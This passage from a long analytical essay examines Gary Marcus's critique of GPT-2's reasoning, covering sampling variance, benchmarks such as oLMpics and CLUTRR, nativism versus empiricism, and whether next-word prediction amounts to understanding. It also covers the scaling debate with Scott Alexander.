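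The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had the same trouble. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), she described using a public demo of the 774-million-parameter version. She had to run one prompt several times before she got a passage that read as though a person wrote it. On another run, the program wrote that boiling water "turns into iced water".

Some of this variation comes from the random draws. The commenter who mentioned DeepMind's work also discussed a prompt for which the right continuation was 6. GPT-2 might well give 6 a probability of only 80%. Its most likely answer would then be correct, but it would still get about one run in five wrong. The chance of at least one wrong answer in five runs would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A published wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether GPT-2 gave the right answer a low probability or a fairly high one.

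The variation is still informative, because if GPT-2 had given "Greek" a probability of 99%, three runs would have produced three correct answers 97% of the time. Marcus got only one correct answer, so GPT-2 had evidently divided the probability among several languages, even though the prompt included the country Delphi is in.

A tester can remove the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program draws each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its original probability. As T approaches zero, it chooses the most likely token every time. When Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020, they had a colleague run every test at temperature zero and all but nine of them again at 0.7. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* gives the results of all 157 tests, including the successes. The GPT-2 essay has nothing comparable.

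### The pilot benchmark

The essay's closest thing to a measurement is GPT-2's score of about 20.6% on the pilot benchmark of December 2019. Marcus printed two of the benchmark's items in his February paper. In one, the narrator dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, hasn't picked them up yet, and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". In the other, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 answered "seventeen" instead of seven.

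Like the essay, the benchmark dealt with keeping track of where things are and how many there are. In the essay, Marcus gave only the score, which he credited to "GPT" without a version number. He didn't say how many questions there were or how well people did on them.

If each answer was marked right or wrong, the smallest test that could produce a score of 20.6% has 34 questions, with seven answered correctly. A test of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-2 had to produce its own answers, so its score isn't comparable with one on a multiple-choice test, where guessing among five options would earn about 20%.

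### What did the two larger studies find?

Marcus cited two systematic studies as further evidence that reasoning in such systems was "unreliable, at best". Both are much more careful than his own tests, but neither tested GPT-2.

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) wrote eight tests of simple reasoning, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and gave them to versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models are also Transformers, but they learn to fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the six tests that the models could attempt without further training. Two of the researchers supplied the human scores.

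| Task | Example | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two ages | Is a 21-year-old younger or older than a 35-year-old? | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| Compare two sizes | Is an aeroplane larger or smaller than a house? | 50 | 84 | 100 |
| Handle opposites | "It was [not/really] hot, it was really cold" | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Find a shared category | What are a ferry and a floatplane both a type of? | 33 | 53 | 85 |
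| Judge how often | Does a chicken never, rarely, sometimes, often or always have horns? | 20 | 22 | 91 |
| Find the oldest of three | Is the first, second or third person the oldest? | 33 | 33 | 100 |

The researchers then trained the models on up to about 4,000 examples of each task and compared them with simpler systems that hadn't first learned from large amounts of text. The best model's score on how often things happen rose to 57%, but a simple system reached 56%, so the model had learned the task almost entirely from the examples rather than from its earlier training. By this standard, every model failed on four of the eight tasks.

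The successes were fragile. The largest RoBERTa compared ages almost perfectly within the normal human range but failed outside it. It got 76% right when the researchers asked about years of birth instead, but only 12% when they kept the wording about birth and put in numbers that looked like ages. It had apparently relied on the numbers rather than the wording, which is very close to what Marcus meant by "pointillistic".

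In *CLUTRR* (2019), Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues tested whether programs could work out family relationships from short stories. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and telephones his brother, Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The program has to work out that Brett is Jim's grandfather. The researchers used a computer to generate a random family tree, picked a chain of facts from it, and turned the chain into a story using sentences written by paid volunteers. They trained the programs on chains of two or three facts, or of two to four, and tested them on chains of up to ten.

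Programs that read the stories did much worse than one given the family tree directly. In one comparison on short chains, the program with the tree got everything right. The best text reader, which combined BERT with an older type of network, got 67%, and BERT alone got 37%. All the programs did worse on longer chains.

Marcus cited the study as evidence about reasoning, but much of the difficulty was in reading the stories. When Sinha and colleagues built the test stories from the same sentences as the training stories, the text readers became competitive with the program that had the tree, even on combinations of relationships that were not in the training stories. The program with the tree also had weaknesses. If it had not been trained on stories with distractions, adding true but unnecessary facts about the people in the chain lowered its score from 100% to 24%. Language models have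 since improved greatly at this task. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), the strongest ones rank above every other system without hand-written rules.

### How much can a few prompts prove?

In October 2019 the linguist Mark Liberman was already criticizing how people judged GPT-2. According to *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019), he called the method "evaluation by demonstration" and said AI researchers had learned to distrust it 40 or 50 years earlier. He was writing about a journalist's experience with the program, but his warning applies equally to a critic who shows its failures. Marcus made a similar complaint about The Economist's interview with GPT-2, because the magazine had left out four weaker answers for every one it printed. He described the failures he showed as typical and printed some successes, but he didn't say how many prompts he had tried.

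Alexander later quoted nine of the failures. How much they reveal about GPT-2's success rate depends on how many prompts Marcus tried. If Marcus had written nine prompts in advance and GPT-2 had failed them all, its true success rate on such prompts would probably be below about 28%, because a program that succeeds 28% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing nine in a row. If he had tried ninety and kept the nine worst, we could infer almost nothing about the rate from them.

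Alexander's main objection in Astral Codex Ten was to the prompts. Marcus wanted answers, but several of his prompts read like the openings of stories. Americans who grew up in Trenton or Cleveland don't normally tell other Americans that they speak fluent English, so if one of them boasts of being fluent in a language, Spanish is a sensible guess. The word "now" in the prompt about the keys suggests that they have moved since the narrator left them. The prompt about the broken bottle has a similar problem, since it apparently ended with "leaving roughly", which calls for a quantity right after the statement that all the water has gone.

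Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings of each question and kept the one on which the models did best on average. They still warned that "failure does not entail that the reasoning skill is missing", because the wording might be at fault. Marcus reworded a few of his prompts but had no comparable procedure.

Marcus also had no human baseline. Nearly any adult can add one trophy to two, but it is less clear how people would continue the story about the keys if given its opening. People also do worse on simple reasoning than one might expect. Sinha and colleagues found that paid volunteers working under time pressure got only 40 to 50% of the longer family puzzles right, while trained people with unlimited time got all of them. For *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, his second post of June 2022, Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had put to GPT, and she did only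 a little better than the program. But he tested only one child, and by then he was comparing her with GPT-3.

The objection about stories is fair for the answers about Trenton and Cleveland, and partly fair for the one about the keys. It doesn't excuse the answer about the genie, which makes no sense even in a story, or the answers about the trophies, the frogs, the dry cleaner's and the man from Delphi, where the prompt allows only one sensible answer. Random sampling could explain any one of those mistakes, but someone using the program in 2019 still received the sampled text with the mistakes in it.

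Mitchell describes a study by the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, of the Winograd schemas on which GPT-2 had set its record of about 70%. Some of those sentences contain giveaways. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can get what "they" refers to just because "lions" and "predators" often appear near each other. When the researchers tested GPT-2 on new sentences without such clues, it scored 51%, about the same as guessing. This test is stronger evidence than Marcus's own examples that GPT-2 was unreliable, because it had a fixed set of questions and a known score for guessing.

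The evidence is weaker for Marcus's stronger claim, that GPT-2 "has no idea what it is talking about". *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* describes asking the full model to define "decapitated" in a sentence about Indiana Jones ducking as he enters a cave. The post lists the first ten or so answers in order, good and bad. All involved cutting or killing, but only one mentioned a head.

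## Why did Marcus hold that predicting words is not understanding?

Marcus used the prompts GPT-2 had failed as evidence in an old argument about whether intelligence needs built-in structure. In The Gradient, he traced nativism, the view that it does, from Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. He associated the opposing view, empiricism, with the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. He thought GPT-2 was an unusually strong test of whether experience is enough for intelligence, and that Locke's view had so far failed that test.

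### An experiment on Locke

Chomsky's theory of grammar is an example of nativism. In "The dog that chased the cats is tired", the verb "is" agrees with "dog", even though "cats" is closer. Speakers get this right because they group words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, in a structure linguists draw as a tree. Chomsky argued that children are born with unconscious knowledge that sentences have this structure. Spelke argues that people also have a built-in framework for objects, including the idea that a thing persists as it moves through space and time. Kant made a similar argument about space, time and causality.

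GPT-2 has no built-in trees, categories of noun and verb, or knowledge of objects and places. Marcus admitted that nothing is a completely blank slate, since somebody has to design the network and its learning rule, but he thought GPT-2 came "awfully close". In 1996 the neural network researcher Jeffrey Elman and several psychologists had tried to show that networks could learn language with little built in. GPT-2 learned from about eight million times more data than they had used. Marcus reasoned that if experience were enough, a system with this much of it should understand what it reads.

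Marcus described empiricism as the view that intelligence comes from sensory experience and interaction with the world, and GPT-2 had neither. Slate Star Codex called this objection absurd, because people understand things from text alone all the time, and gave the example of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". But the story shows only that text can convey a scene to readers who already know about babies, shoes and grief, which is easier than teaching the world to a system that starts with nothing.

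Text can teach a network some things about the visual world. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, Sutskever says that networks trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thinks that visual information leaks into text slowly, so a network needs far more words to learn it from text alone than it would if it also had pictures.

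The experiment also had a result that favoured Locke. GPT-2 wrote almost entirely grammatical English without a built-in grammar, and Marcus called it "a triumph for empiricism" while calling for different approaches in the same sentence. Its grammar is good evidence that a machine can learn syntax from examples, but weaker evidence that children can do so without an innate grammar, because they learn from much less language. Sutskever estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and GPT-2's training text had something like ten billion tokens, which is several lifetimes' worth.

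### Thoughts as lists of numbers

Marcus also saw GPT-2 as a test of Geoffrey Hinton's "thought vectors". A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Neural networks for language turn each word into a vector, and training adjusts the numbers so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Hinton liked to point out that people could do arithmetic with the results. In a made-up example with two numbers per word, the first could stand for the country and the second for whether the word names a capital. If France is (1, 0), Italy is (4, 0) and Paris is (1, 1), then

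Paris − France + Italy = (1, 1) − (1, 0) + (4, 0) = (4, 1)

which is the vector for Rome. Real vectors are much longer (the full GPT-2 uses 1,600 numbers for each token), and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for.

A thought vector does the same for a whole sentence. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), described a translation system made of two networks. The first reads an English sentence word by word and produces a vector that represents the thought the sentence expresses. The second turns that vector into French. They wrote that the system's success raised "serious doubts" about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like symbols and rules inside the head.

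Marcus answered that GPT-2, which also runs on vectors, could predict what kind of word should come next but couldn't represent thoughts reliably enough to be useful. However, GPT-2 is an imperfect test of Hinton's idea, because it keeps a vector for every token and can use all of them as it generates text, instead of compressing a sentence into a single vector.

A more basic difficulty is that vectors can carry symbolic structure. Marcus explained one way to do this in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Suppose a program represents "the book is on the table" by adding the vectors for "book" and "table". The sum is the same for "the table is on the book", so it doesn't show which is on top. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's solution was to multiply each thing's vector by a vector for its role before adding. In the simplest case this produces four numbers, which stand for book on top,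 book underneath, table on top and table underneath. The first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second becomes (0, 1, 1, 0).

*Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of Marcus (2003), points out that this only stores the roles, and that a system needs further machinery to reason with them. Still, because lists of numbers (vectors) can store roles, GPT-2's mistakes show at most that its training had not produced vectors that reliably kept track of who did what. They can't show that vectors are the wrong material for thoughts.

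Hinton's side later moved somewhat closer to Marcus's diagnosis. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote that deep learning had fundamental deficiencies that scaling alone could not overcome. They wanted networks that could handle abstract variables and tell types from instances, as the older symbolic programs were meant to do, but with vectors, to keep the advantages of learning from data.

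### Sutskever's claim and Marcus's answer

The sentence Marcus attacked most directly came from a lecture Sutskever gave in March 2019. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), the New Yorker feature on GPT-2, quotes Sutskever as saying that if a machine of this kind, given enough text and computation, could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding".

"Prediction does not equal understanding", Marcus replied. He accepted that people predict as they read. After "the sky is", they expect "blue" and process it faster when it comes. But they also understand words they didn't expect. Shakespeare's audience was probably a little surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but understood him anyway. Marcus added that almost anything interesting we hear includes something we didn't predict.

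For Marcus, understanding language means interpreting it, which involves working out what has happened and keeping track of it. GPT-2 fell short of that when it guessed that a number came next in the prompt about the trophies. Steven Pinker, Marcus's former teacher, raised a similar objection in comments to Seabrook. He described speaking as a box that turns a meaning and an intention into words, and comprehension as a box that does the reverse, whereas GPT-2 takes in words and puts out words.

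Sutskever's claim was about a perfect predictor, and Marcus's evidence was about GPT-2, which was far from one. When Seabrook asked about the claim, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally. He meant that a system that predicts well enough ought to understand, and a system that predicts less well will understand incompletely. Both Marcus and someone who accepted this softer claim would expect GPT-2's mistakes, so the mistakes can't settle the disagreement. The weakness of the softer claim is that a defender can blame any mistake on prediction that isn't yet good enough. Evidence against it would have to come from a series of models whose predictions kept improving while their grasp of events did not.

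It also matters what "perfect" means. Nobody could name the next word every time, because writers have choices. With p(x) for the true probability of the next token and q(x) for the program's, the average loss has two parts:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The first part on the right is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no program can remove. The second is the program's own error, which is zero for a perfect predictor. If "summer's day" had a one in a hundred chance of coming next, a perfect predictor would give it that probability, and it would not have failed if Shakespeare chose those words.

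Marcus's example is therefore an argument against expecting a program to always guess the right word, but not against expecting it to get the probabilities right. A good predictor also has to use the surprising word to predict what follows. Shakespeare goes on to call his subject "more lovely and more temperate", which is much easier to predict if the program has registered the comparison with the weather.

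Even without evidence from GPT-2, Marcus's distinction holds in a limited sense, because perfect prediction doesn't logically guarantee understanding. A table that listed every possible text of 1,024 tokens, the most GPT-2 can take in, with the correct probabilities for the next token would predict perfectly, yet few people would say it understood anything. But the table would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ entries, and no real program could work that way. A real program has to find regularities in the text, and one way to do that is to keep track of the events the text describes. Whether training leads a program to do this is an empirical question, so the distinction alone can't settle it.

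Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He wrote that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Predicting tokens likewise shaped language models, but it need not describe what happens inside them.

He cited research by Anthropic, an AI company, on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve in six-dimensional space, and compares that number with other quantities by rotating the curve. Counting characters is much simpler than following a story, and Claude is far more advanced than GPT-2. But this is a clear case of a network that learned to track something because doing so helped it predict.

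### The last line of a detective story

In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. He argued that the better a program predicts that name, the better it must have understood the plot.

A short version shows how this would work. A necklace is in a locked box, and the only key is in the pocket of a green coat. Ann wears the coat to the village at seven. At eight she comes back and lends it, with the key, to Boris, who wears it until midnight. Clara and David never touch it. At nine somebody unlocks the box with the key and takes the necklace. The text stops partway through the inspector's sentence, "The thief is".

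A program that predicts only that a suspect's name comes next might give each of the four names a probability of 0.25, for a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Tracking which names appear near "coat" could at best rule out Clara and David, lowering the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. To do much better, the program has to use the order of events. If it works out who had the coat at nine and gives Boris a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.05. Predicting the name well therefore requires what Marcus called interpretation, or a very good substitute for it.

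Marcus could reply that readers often understand a detective novel without guessing the criminal, and that the genre depends on this. This supports his view that successful prediction isn't a measure of human understanding. It is a weaker objection to Sutskever's argument, because the inspector usually then explains the crime, and a program that hadn't followed the plot would predict the explanation badly too.

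Another possible reply is that a program could get the name right for the wrong reason. Crime writers often make the least obvious suspect the culprit, and a program could learn this habit without keeping track of any coats, so one correct name would prove little. A tester could change the story so that Ann keeps the coat all evening. A program that had followed the events would switch to Ann, but one that relied on that habit might not.

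Marcus could also say that someone who understands a story can answer questions about it that the author never thought of, such as where the key was at half past seven. But a tester can turn any such question into a prediction task by writing "At half past seven, the key was in the pocket of" and letting the program continue. A program that predicted all of these continuations perfectly could do in words nearly everything that a person who understood the story could do. Marcus would then have to argue either that training won't produce such a program or that understanding requires more than giving the right answers.

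Neural networks could already do a little of this tracking before GPT-2. LeCun and colleagues described one that read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered "where is Frodo now?" Its designers gave it a separate memory to store the story because ordinary networks retained information poorly. The example partly supports both sides, because the network learned from data but needed extra built-in structure.

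### What *The Algebraic Mind* said was missing

Marcus had been arguing since the late 1990s that popular kinds of neural network lacked something that minds have. In the opening chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2003), in *Cognitive Architecture*, divided the idea that the mind manipulates symbols into three claims that could each be true or false separately:

- The mind represents relationships between variables, which are placeholders like the x in algebra. "Add -ing to any verb" is a rule of this kind, and works even for a verb nobody has heard before.
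- The mind builds complex representations out of simpler ones, so that it can distinguish a book on a table from a table on a book.
- The mind distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as Felix from cats in general.

The third claim is closely related to the prompt about the keys in the pub. Keys in general could be anywhere, but the narrator's keys are in a particular place that a reader has to remember.

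Marcus left open the possibility that some neural networks could do these things. He noted that researchers had shown in 1943 how to build logical operations out of simple artificial neurons, and he thought the brain probably implements symbols in a similar way. He was criticizing a popular type of network, the multilayer perceptron, when trained by the usual method, backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of the error.

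He illustrated the problem with a tiny example. A network learns to copy four binary digits from the examples 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and then gets 1111. People who see these examples say the answer is 1111. Marcus's network usually answered 1110. All of the training examples end in 0, and the rule for adjusting a connection from an input is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input

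When the input is 0, the weight change is 0, so the network learns nothing about what to do when the last digit is 1. It does learn that the last digit of the output should always be 0. Marcus stressed that this conclusion is sound given the data, since a final 1 never occurred. But people notice that each digit is the same as the one above it and apply that rule to every column.

Babies seem to generalise in a similar way. In a study published in 1999, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The babies then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables. They paid attention for longer when the pattern changed ("wo fe fe") than when it stayed the same ("wo fe wo"). The babies couldn't have relied on remembering particular syllables, so the researchers concluded that they had learned an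 abstract rule.

Marcus also tested a forerunner of GPT-2, a small network that Elman had built to predict the next word of simple sentences. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", then gave it "a blicket is a". People would say "blicket", but the network did not, even when Marcus first trained it on other sentences containing the word, such as "the bee sniffs the blicket". Elman replied with an example in which his network did generalise, but Marcus objected that the example involved a different kind of rule.

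This argument doesn't apply directly to GPT-2. Elman's network had a separate input for each word, so what it learned about "rose" did not transfer to "blicket". GPT-2 splits an unfamiliar word into fragments that were common in its training data. A Transformer also applies the same learned operations at every position in a text, which lets it learn to copy an earlier word, whatever that word is. This may help explain why GPT-2 was good at sticking to the characters in a story, one of the strengths Marcus listed.

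The broader worry about generalising to new cases lasted longer. In November 2025, Sutskever himself said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Did GPT-2's grammar count for nothing?

In late 2019, shortly before Marcus's essay, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "Human psycholinguists: a critical appraisal" in reply to this line of thought. Nostalgebraist, who by then worked on AI, had read *The Algebraic Mind* with enthusiasm as a teenager and still agreed with it, but complained that Marcus and Pinker had stopped being curious about language just when a machine had learned to write.

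Nostalgebraist recalled that in 2001 neural networks struggled even with the English past tense. In his book, Marcus had surveyed 21 networks built for that task and found that the best came closest to taking any verb stem and adding "-ed". Eighteen years later, GPT-2 handled agreement, irregular verbs and long nested clauses all at once, and could imitate an author's style after some extra training. Pinker had told Seabrook that GPT-2 wouldn't consistently produce the right agreement because it doesn't retain how a phrase began, but nostalgebraist said it almost always produced the right agreement.

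Marcus had written in September 2019 that deep learning had no direct way of handling compositionality, or how a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. Nostalgebraist answered that by the standard of Marcus's own book, a network only had to handle compositionality, whether directly or not. Either GPT-2 had learned compositionality and Marcus was wrong about deep learning, or a machine could write fluent prose without something linguists had thought essential. Nostalgebraist thought linguists had learned something important in either case, but were ignoring it and complaining that GPT-2 didn't know anything about the world.

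Readers disagreed about how surprised linguists should have been. One said linguists had long believed that people choose words by association, so GPT-2 merely put a familiar idea into practice. Another quoted Corey Washington, a former linguist, who said he would have bet heavily against the method before seeing the results. Nostalgebraist pointed out that association might explain why people choose one noun over another, but that no linguist had expected it to produce syntax.

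The criticism is fair to Pinker, whose prediction about agreement was wrong, but only partly fair to Marcus. His essay in The Gradient fits the pattern nostalgebraist described, because he lists fluent grammar first among GPT-2's strengths and then treats its failure to follow events as the "dealbreaker". But telling a book on a table from a table on a book, and Felix from other cats, was already central to his theory in 2001, so he didn't invent that demand to avoid admitting defeat. GPT-2 met the grammatical part of the challenge, and nostalgebraist accepted that it lacked common sense. GPT-2 also gave mixed results on the "wug test", in which children show that they know a rule by applying it to a made-up word.

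About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and withdrew some of it. The main claim, that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that scholars should have used it to revisit their old debates, still seemed right. But nostalgebraist now thought it misleading to argue, as the essay had, that Transformers succeeded because they had the kind of built-in structure Marcus had called for. Marcus had wanted designers to build in knowledge about language, and nobody had designed the Transformer to do that. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 had also suggested that older networks might do as well with enough data and computing, and that Transformers worked on images, video and mathematics too, so they were probably just a good general-purpose design.

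Nostalgebraist had also changed his view of Marcus. In the essay, he had assumed that Marcus shared his outlook and was misreading the evidence. A year later, he thought Marcus was committed to the idea that systems like GPT-2 were fundamentally mistaken, and would hold to it whatever they achieved.

The retraction about structure is awkward for Marcus. If the Transformer has no special structure for language, he was right to treat GPT-2 as a test of empiricism. But GPT-2 would then have learned its grammar almost entirely from data, which would make its success with syntax stronger evidence for Locke than nostalgebraist first claimed.

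## Can one model's failures show that the method will fail?

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of Locke's ideas, and so judged a whole method by one program. In his second post of June 2022, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that GPT-2's mistakes had never been much evidence about larger programs of the same kind.

### How small was GPT-2?

Marcus had written in 2020 that empiricism had been given every advantage, since systems like GPT-2 had billions of dollars behind them and hardly any systems had more training data. Alexander thought GPT-2 had one great disadvantage, its small size. It had about 1 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. For the brain, he wrote, the responsible answer is that nobody knows how to make the comparison, and "the irresponsible answer is 100 trillion". By that figure, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and could reason a little, and GPT-3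 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. Alexander couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that no such program would ever match a brain.

The 100 trillion figure is roughly the number of connections between the brain's nerve cells, and nobody has shown that a connection does the same work as a parameter. A bigger problem is that the comparison assumes GPT-2 is something like a small brain, which Marcus denied. A honeybee's brain has about as many connections as GPT-2 has parameters, and bees remember where the hive is, so small size can't be the whole reason GPT-2 lost track of the keys in the pub. A nativist would say that a bee is born with machinery for keeping track of places.

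Size is also a poor measure of how far a method has to go, because researchers keep getting more out of the same computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to match a brain and projected that companies could afford it in the 2050s. Alexander thinks most of her assumptions held up, but she expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, and the real figure was about 200%. At that rate, a program needs only a third as much computation as the year before to do the same job.

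Alexander's argument doesn't need to appeal to the brain, though. A small model will probably reason badly even if the method has a great future. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and Gwern admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to being as surprised as most people that the gains hadn't tailed off.

### From 20% to 40%, and then where?

Alexander asked readers to imagine an ideal benchmark containing every reasoning problem a person might be given. If GPT-2 got 20% right and GPT-3 got 40%, he asked, why shouldn't some later model, perhaps GPT-10, get 100%? Marcus agreed that each model solved more than the last, and Alexander complained that Marcus couldn't name a specific kind of problem that the series would never solve.

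Two scores aren't enough to tell whether larger models will reach 100%. The table extends the scores in three ways. The straight line adds 20 points for each hundredfold increase in model size. The S-curve multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor with each increase, so it flattens as it nears 100%. The last column assumes a ceiling of 50% and closes two-thirds of the remaining gap with each increase.

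| Parameters | Straight line | S-curve | Ceiling at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 billion | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 trillion | 60 | 64 | 47 |
| 100 trillion | 70 | 74 | 48 |
| 1,000 trillion | 80 | 83 | 49 |

Even the straight line reaches only 70% at Alexander's figure for the brain, and it reaches 100% at a size a thousand times larger. Someone who had seen only GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't have told the three curves apart.

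An average score also doesn't show which questions a model is getting better at. Suppose 60% of the problems on a test can be solved by their resemblance to familiar text, while the other 40% require keeping track of events. A program's score could rise from 20% to 60% without any progress on the second group. Marcus believed something like this was happening.

### Fixed examples and unfixed problems

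In his first reply, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. He attributed this to larger stores of data about how people string words together. He saw "zero qualitative change" and said the programs still lacked cognitive models of the world. In his second reply, he described these as models of a changing world that a system can build, question and reason about, and keep in a reliable long-term memory.

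Marcus therefore thought people should ask whether the same kinds of failure turned up in newer programs, not whether those programs could pass the old prompts. In 2020, he and Davis had sorted GPT-3's failures into six kinds: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He doubted that anyone would seriously claim that a later model had solved any of them.

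Marcus gave a recent example. Researchers had just found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised GPT-3's scores on well-known tests. Davis got the technique to fail on his first try by saying that Sally's cow died yesterday and asking when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow would take a few hours and that a new cow would take nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months. The answer has the form of an argument but misses the fact that death is permanent.

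The cow is a good example of what worried Marcus, but the fact that such examples are easy to find is hard to interpret without counting how often the program fails. If a program gets a share f of questions wrong, a tester needs on average 1/f questions to find a mistake. That is fewer than two questions for a program that fails 60% of the time, and 20 for one that fails 5% of the time. A tester could find plenty of mistakes in either program in an afternoon. Marcus expected the next model to give fewer absurd answers per attempt, and thought breaking it might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. That would be a real improvement, even if he could always break the model eventually.

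Davis's sharper criticism was that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older models got wrong. If a program has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and its successor is no better, the successor will still get about half of the first program's failures right, which looks like a large improvement. Retesting only the failures also misses any questions that the first program got right and the successor gets wrong.

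Marcus also had an excuse for his thin evidence. OpenAI had promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never provided it, so they relied on someone from Twitter for the tests they published that August. He wrote that anyone working that way could form at most "a pretty good hunch". That description is fair, and it applies even more strongly to the GPT-2 essay.

### Is a world model a separate part?

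Alexander took Marcus to be arguing that people have a special skill, world-modelling, and that GPT must lack it, because a system with this skill would never make GPT's ridiculous mistakes. On this reading, adding more text could not supply the skill. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that people don't have world models in that sense either. He said they have messy habits of thought that come close to a world model when they work well.

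Alexander's evidence was that people make similar mistakes when their brains are working below their best. The five-year-old who answered Marcus's questions scored 73%, against 63% for GPT-3, though she presumably had all the same brain parts as an adult. Alexander had once dreamt that his bride didn't turn up and he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which made perfect sense to him at the time. He also cited Constantin on readers who aren't concentrating, and the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen.

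Alexander concluded that the mind starts by predicting patterns and builds more and more abstract layers on top, until some of them behave like logic. He thought the brain's anatomy fit this view. If one area dies, another can usually take over. Most people have a reading area in about the same part of the brain, although writing is too recent for one to have evolved. He also thought the roughly five million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged were long enough for brains to grow, but not for a fundamentally new design to evolve. By 2026 he was stating the idea more confidently, writing on Astral Codex Ten that language models probably have world models for the same reason brains do.

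In 2022 he was much less sure. "I'm honestly close to 50-50 here", he wrote, and he allowed that the prefrontal cortex might turn out to be special after all. He objected only to Marcus's apparent certainty that scaling couldn't work.

Luria's interviews are weaker support than they seem. The man refused to reason from a stranger's premises, but he presumably knew where he had left his own animals, and GPT-2 couldn't keep track of that sort of thing. The child is a better comparison because she answered the same questions as GPT-2.

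Marcus dismissed the argument from human error in a footnote. People are bad at arithmetic, he wrote, but nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence just because their machine makes arithmetic mistakes. He was right about what engineers should aim for. But Alexander was using human mistakes to show that a mistake doesn't mean a part is missing, and Marcus didn't answer that in the footnote.

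Philosophers have since examined this kind of inference in detail. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call it the robustness strategy and break it down as follows:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails one of these tasks.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

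They accept this pattern of argument but point out that it works only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Chatbots used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", for instance, because they received the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry". That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People often judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't judge such probabilities.

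*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an unequal comparison between people and language models. Researchers had found that people did better on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The paper also describes an experimental model that can use more or fewer internal steps on a question. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars and having to buy larger jars because the "___ were too big". It preferred "jars" when it used few steps and "glow sticks" when it used more, without any further training.

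GPT-2 had to begin its answer without working anything out first, so some of its failures may have had a similar cause. But that explanation needs to be tested by removing the supposed obstacle, and if the failure remains, the explanation was wrong. Even if GPT-2 did lack an ability, Marcus also needed to show that larger models would lack it too.

### How far should the failures have moved anyone?

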